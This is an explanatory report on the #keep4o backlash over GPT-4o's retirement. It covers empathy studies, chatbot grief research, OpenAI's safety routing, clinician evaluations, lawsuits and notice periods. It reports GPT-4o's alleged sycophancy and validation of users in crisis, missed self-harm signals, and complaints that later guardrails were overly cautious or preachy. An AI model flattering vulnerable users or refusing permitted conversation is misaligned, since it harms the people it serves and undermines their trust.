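The models' empathy scores did not differ significantly in statistical terms, though GPT-4o's was the lowest. The newer models were better at spotting a crisis but worse at avoiding risky advice. In the self-harm conversation, GPT-4o's average score for crisis detection fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8. Each model was run five times, so these scores are a warning sign rather than a precise estimate.

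The test was a poor match for what users had experienced, so these results are weak evidence against the complaint that later models were colder. It used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, a year before the protest, and did not include GPT-5. It did include GPT-5-mini, which is a smaller model, and o4-mini, which was included only because of a configuration error. Wu notes that developers could use ChatGPT's newer version of GPT-4o through the API, under the name chatgpt-4o-latest, until 17 February 2026.

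A bigger problem is that Keeman and Keeman told all three models to "be warm, helpful, and honest", although they wanted to measure default behaviour. A model that is warm only when asked would pass this test. The scores were also close to the maximum, which left little room for differences to show. No human rated the replies, and the paper discloses that the scoring tool belongs to the first author's company.

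The results suggest that the newer models could produce empathetic replies when told to. They provide little evidence about whether GPT-5 felt colder in ChatGPT in August 2025, when OpenAI itself saw a need to make it warmer.

Keeman and Keeman have another explanation for what users felt. GPT-4o's empathy scores varied more than GPT-5-mini's, so they think it had occasional moments of striking understanding that people remembered. They did not test this on users. o4-mini is a problem for this explanation because its empathy scores varied even more in their data, but it inspired no comparable movement. They reply that o4-mini was mainly a developers' model, but ChatGPT subscribers could select it too.

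A more promising explanation is that GPT-5 gave advice when people wanted someone to listen. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 49 models in short emotional conversations with a simulated user. On a ten-point scale for holding back unwanted advice, GPT-5 scored 2.44 points below GPT-4.1. Its average across all nine measures was only 0.32 points lower, so an overall score would have hidden most of the change. Telling GPT-5 to listen and not try to solve the problem raised its score for holding back advice by 3.46 points, putting it above GPT-4.1's usual score.

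That comparison doesn't include GPT-4o, and language models did the scoring here too. But it fits Keeman and Keeman's finding that newer models are more willing to give advice, and it might help explain why some users found GPT-5 condescending. It also suggests that OpenAI could have changed this behaviour without bringing back an old model.

*Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction* claims objective support for the users' complaint, giving warmth scores from the 2025 test of 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.00 for GPT-5. But it also lists GPT-5's average reply length as 8, against 1,018 for GPT-4o. The test probably collected mostly empty or cut-off replies from GPT-5, which can't show anything about its warmth.

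### Grief and closure

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) looked at how people cope when a relationship with a chatbot ends. The three MIT Media Lab researchers used a language model to find relevant posts in five Reddit forums, then read about 800 of them closely. Most of the posts in the pool came from a forum for Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, so the findings apply to GPT-4o only by analogy.

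People who gave a chatbot a name and spoke of it as a partner or relative tended to describe intense grief, while those who thought of it as a tool were more often annoyed. What people did next depended a good deal on whether they believed the loss was permanent. Those who thought their companion was still there behind new restrictions kept trying to recover it, for example by feeding old conversations into another model. "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain," one wrote. People who considered the loss final were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on.

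Users who ended the relationship themselves showed the most closure, even when the decision hurt. Choosing to leave may have helped them, but people who are ready to leave are also more likely to do so. The researchers propose that companies provide clear endings and let users decide when they happen. They drew up example screens but did not test whether the screens reduce distress.

If the pattern holds for GPT-4o, restoring it in August 2025 had a drawback. OpenAI brought the model back but left open how long it would stay, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues saw people get stuck in that kind of uncertainty.

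They also found many users who thought they could carry a companion's "essence" to another service. Lai saw few attempts to do this and concluded that GPT-4o's users considered the companion inseparable from the model. The difference may come from where each looked. People campaigning to get a model back have little reason to post about moving elsewhere, while companion forums are a natural place to ask for help with moving.

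### How common was attachment, and did it do harm?

Wu's study covers 6,270 people who posted under the hashtag, fewer than one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users at the time of the launch. Most attached users probably never posted under it, so the count can't be used to estimate how many there were. Lai's 27% can't be applied to ChatGPT's users as a whole, because it describes posts from a campaign to save the model. OpenAI later said that 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o each day, but people can use a model daily without being attached to it. The obvious way to find out how many users were attached would be to survey a random sample of them.

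It is even harder to tell whether attachment helped or harmed people. Lai quotes users who credited GPT-4o with relieving their anxiety or depression, and there is no reason to doubt that many felt better. Keeman and Keeman found that an older version could miss signs of self-harm. Someone may feel understood by a chatbot that has failed to notice they are in danger. Neither study shows whether users got better or worse over time, because Keeman and Keeman used scripted characters and the posts Lai quotes record how someone felt on one day.

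Answering this would require following people over time and comparing those who lost the model with similar people who kept it. OpenAI created two such groups in August 2025 when it restored GPT-4o for paying users but not for free users. It could have surveyed both, though it would have had to account for subscribers already relying more heavily on ChatGPT.

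## What OpenAI changed afterwards, up to GPT-4o's retirement

Paying users kept GPT-4o for six months after the protest. In that time OpenAI tried to make its newer models pleasant enough to replace GPT-4o and began passing some of its conversations to other models.

### Warmer models

GPT-5 had launched with four preset personalities for ChatGPT (Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd). Turley thought letting people choose a personality might settle the argument over tone. In *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*, he said he really liked Robot but many people did not, and he promised to bring the warmth they missed to GPT-5 itself. Altman hoped the warmer GPT-5 would be "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o", according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to keep 4o model after user backlash* (2025).

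OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer on 15 August, then released GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. OpenAI (2026) wrote that feedback from GPT-4o's users had "directly shaped" both models. It cited improvements in personality, more help with creative ideas, and new settings that let users pick a base style such as Friendly and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm.

OpenAI kept adjusting the tone. On 22 January 2026 it made GPT-5.2 Instant "more conversational" by default. On 10 February, three days before GPT-4o left ChatGPT, it updated GPT-5.2 Instant, GPT-4o's replacement, to be "more measured and grounded in tone", according to its release notes.

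Some GPT-4o users also had complaints that a warmth setting was unlikely to fix. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that they blamed GPT-5.2's guardrails, which discouraged the kind of relationship they had with GPT-4o. OpenAI partly agreed, since its retirement notice described the improvements as "now in place" but promised further work on "overly cautious or preachy responses".

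### Safety routing

On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, alleging that ChatGPT had acted as a "suicide coach". The same day, OpenAI published a post about people in crisis, *Helping people when they need it most* (Belanger, 2025, *Critics slam OpenAI's parental controls while users rage, "Treat us like adults"*). In it, the company admitted that its safeguards had sometimes failed and reported that GPT-5 gave poor responses in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o.

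A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced safety routing. ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those in which a user showed signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently and had been harder to manipulate into breaking them.

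By late September, GPT-4o users were complaining that another model was answering them. On 27 September, Turley confirmed that OpenAI had started testing a system that might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Each switch applied to a single message, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

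"Sensitive and emotional topics" covers far more than acute distress. The Decoder describes a technical review by a user named Lex, who found that harmless personal messages and questions about the chatbot's own persona or awareness often went to a stricter model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety".

Altman had promised in August that ChatGPT would show which model was answering, but seven weeks later users had to ask. Unannounced switches most bothered the people who had just won GPT-4o back. In *Complaints about secretly switching models*, a user who described an emotional bond with GPT-4o wrote that ChatGPT still displayed GPT-4o's name after switching to GPT-5. The user could accept GPT-5 but wanted to know "who I'm talking to".

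Subscribers could not turn the routing off. In *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, Nield quotes one subscriber who called the model picker "basically UI theater". Nield accepted that OpenAI had a duty to vulnerable users, but compared the experience to watching television with the parental controls locked and no children in the house.

OpenAI had announced the policy publicly, so the charge of secrecy is partly unfair. But users couldn't tell from a blog post when a different model had replied to them mid-conversation. ChatGPT marked some replies "Used GPT-5", and OpenAI wrote a help page about the label. A user in the forum thread *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* complained that the mobile app still gave no clear sign of a switch.

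On 3 October OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, the fast model, and judged that it now handled distress as well as GPT-5 Thinking. From then on, GPT-5 Instant answered sensitive messages sent to GPT-4o. Users got these replies sooner, but the replies came from GPT-5, which many of them had rejected.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI published its evidence on 27 October in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated how often three kinds of conversation occurred across ChatGPT, and asked psychiatrists and psychologists to compare the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o on difficult examples of each.

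| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Undesired responses, new GPT-5 against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 42% fewer |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 52% fewer |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 39% fewer |

Altman had said earlier that month that ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users, according to Willison's (2025) *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*. Of 800 million users, 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI was looking for attachment that came at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations, so the estimate should not include people who were merely fond of a model. It covers every model in ChatGPT and doesn't show how many of the 1.2 million used GPT-4o.

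The comparison with GPT-4o used more than 1,800 responses, and the clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time. OpenAI gave only relative reductions, so a 42% drop could mean a fall from 50% to 29%, or from 10% to 5.8%. Neither set of rates would apply to everyday use, because the company had picked conversations likely to go wrong.

In an automated test of more than 1,000 hard conversations about emotional reliance, the new GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 97% of the time. The version of 15 August, which OpenAI had made warmer after the protest and which was its default model for seven weeks, did so 50% of the time. The added warmth may not have caused the lower score, since OpenAI gave no score for the colder version before it.

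The test also depends on what OpenAI wanted. In its example of a good reply, ChatGPT tells a user who prefers talking to AI over people that it is there to add to what people give them, "not replace them". That same day OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discouraging language that could foster isolation or emotional reliance, even when a user sees the assistant as a companion. OpenAI now defined some of what people loved in GPT-4o as a fault.

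The figures also help explain why routing caught so many harmless messages. OpenAI acknowledged that a system that finds a useful share of rare conversations will raise false alarms. The three kinds in the table make up at most 0.09% of messages, so a detector that caught all of them and wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest would still flag about 11 harmless messages for every worrying one. OpenAI gave no error rate for its router, but false alarms are a better explanation than the suspicion in the same forum thread that it was rerouting messages to save resources, since at first it was sending them to the more expensive reasoning models.

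None of this measures whether people were better off after a switch. In a case file addressed to OpenAI, the #Keep4o Community (2026) cites one of the few attempts to ask them, a survey of 645 GPT-4o users. Only 3% said the guardrails had led them to reach out to other people, and 47% of current users said they had lost support at a critical moment. The respondents chose to take part in a survey about losing GPT-4o, so they probably included few people who had found the routing helpful.

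### The lawsuits

After the Raines sued, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more lawsuits in California state courts on 6 November 2025. Four concerned people who had died by suicide, and three came from people who blamed ChatGPT for delusions or breakdowns.

The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had squeezed months of safety testing into a week to release GPT-4o ahead of Google, despite internal warnings that the model was dangerously sycophantic. They called the chatbot's tendency to validate users and keep them talking a defect, though it was much of what the #keep4o movement wanted to save.

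OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it trained ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support. In its answer to the Raines that month, it denied causing Adam's death. It argued that he had broken its terms of use by getting around the safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. ChatGPT could still have given harmful replies elsewhere in the same conversations, and OpenAI's August post had listed long conversations as one area where its safeguards needed strengthening.

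### Retirement, and "plenty of notice"

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. By Wu's count, that was 641 days after the model's release. On the same day, OpenAI also retired GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and the Instant and Thinking versions of GPT-5, the model that had been meant to replace GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April in Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks.

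OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o because the newer models had improved and few people still used it. It did not mention the lawsuits or its own finding that GPT-4o handled emotional reliance worse. Wu records that in November the OpenAI employee roon had called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon, in a post he later deleted.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports a fuller version of this view, in which the campaign was itself evidence of the danger because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. That may describe some users. But by this reasoning any protest would be evidence of danger, even though people also fight to keep things that are good for them.

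Altman had promised in August that OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" before removing GPT-4o again. Turley told The Verge that people would get a heads-up "just like we do in the API and on our enterprise plans". In a livestream on 28 October, Altman said that OpenAI had no current plans to retire the model and that adults should make their own choices, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI live blog*.

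Three weeks later, OpenAI told developers that it would shut down chatgpt-4o-latest, the API counterpart to ChatGPT's GPT-4o. It announced GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT ten weeks after that.

| Model | Notice given | End of access | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| chatgpt-4o-latest, in the API | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 91 |
| GPT-4o, in ChatGPT | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 |
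| GPT-4.5, in ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 |
| o3, in ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 |

By Turley's standard, OpenAI broke its promise. Developers had six times as long as ChatGPT's users to prepare for nearly the same event. The promise of "plenty" of notice is vaguer, but OpenAI gave 15 days, fewer than the 20 it had given for GPT-4 in 2025, when it had promised nothing. In OpenAI's defence, Altman had warned in August that usage would decide how long GPT-4o stayed, so subscribers had reason to think of it as temporary, although his remark in October gave them reason to stop worrying.

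The longer notice periods for o3 and GPT-4.5 suggest that OpenAI had reconsidered, or at least that it could give more than two weeks. It is harder to understand why GPT-4.5 got only a third of the notice that o3 did.

### Who were the 0.1%?

OpenAI wrote that "only 0.1% of users" were still choosing GPT-4o each day, without giving the number of users. Quiroz-Gutierrez assumed 100 million daily users and estimated about 100,000 people. 100 million is probably too low, because it would mean that only one in eight of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users opened it on a given day. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of weekly users, the number of people is about 800,000.

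The percentage is more misleading than the missing total. The phrase "of users" appears to include free users, who had not been able to choose GPT-4o since August. If about 2% of users paid, as Mowshowitz's figure implies, then 0.1% of all users is 5% of subscribers. If 5% paid, it is 2% of subscribers. Subscribers probably also use ChatGPT on more days than free users, which would lower the share further.

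A daily count also misses anyone who opened GPT-4o once a week for a particular project. By January, OpenAI had been routing messages away from the model for four months. In the movement's survey, 97% of former users gave routing as a reason for leaving. Those respondents were not typical, but OpenAI's routing surely caused some of the fall in use.

Even so, the figure supports OpenAI's main point. On any of these assumptions, the great majority of subscribers had GPT-4o in their menu but used something else on a typical day. Usage figures cannot show how much the rest would lose.

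### The movement after February

Users had two weeks to persuade OpenAI to keep GPT-4o. When Altman appeared on the TBPN podcast on 6 February, thousands of messages about the model came into the live chat. He didn't address the retirement directly, but said relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept". Four days later, the #keep4o movement accused the company of a "calculated breach of trust" in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026).

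Others tried to train a substitute on their own computers with the API and GPT-4o itself. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that healthy people might be fine after losing a favourite chatbot, but that the most attached could grieve as they would for a friend.

Posting under the hashtag declined after the retirement. Some users asked OpenAI to release the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so they could run it themselves. The case file of May 2026 asked for GPT-4o's return or a "Legacy Tier", an extra subscription to GPT-4o with a suggested daily allowance of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments in which usage is measured), or 200,000 at a higher price. It noted that Anthropic had kept its old model Claude Opus 3 available to paying subscribers.

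The proposal answers the objection about cost fairly well, since users would pay for what they used, but it leaves out the staff needed to maintain an old model. It also asks that the model never be updated. OpenAI would then be selling an unchanged version of a product that plaintiffs blame for several deaths, which is probably a bigger obstacle than money. The proposal reports that OpenAI had not responded to the community and asks for a written reply within three weeks.

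Developers could still use some versions of GPT-4o through the API. Wu notes that OpenAI had planned in March 2025 to preserve ChatGPT's improved GPT-4o as a dated version, which developers could have kept using, but never did so for the later model. When chatgpt-4o-latest ended, the GPT-4o that people had been defending also disappeared from the API, leaving only versions from 2024.

OpenAI shut down the first of these, from May 2024, on 23 October 2026, six months after announcing the date on its *Deprecations* page. It will shut down the last two, from August and November 2024, on 14 January 2027. It announced this on 14 October, 92 days ahead, although its policy promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. The minimum for specialised variants is three months, but OpenAI's examples don't suggest that these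 two qualify. On 30 October a developer complained on OpenAI's community forum that the shutdown came "without required notice".

OpenAI plans to shut down the original GPT-5 in the API on 11 December 2026, almost five weeks before the last of GPT-4o.
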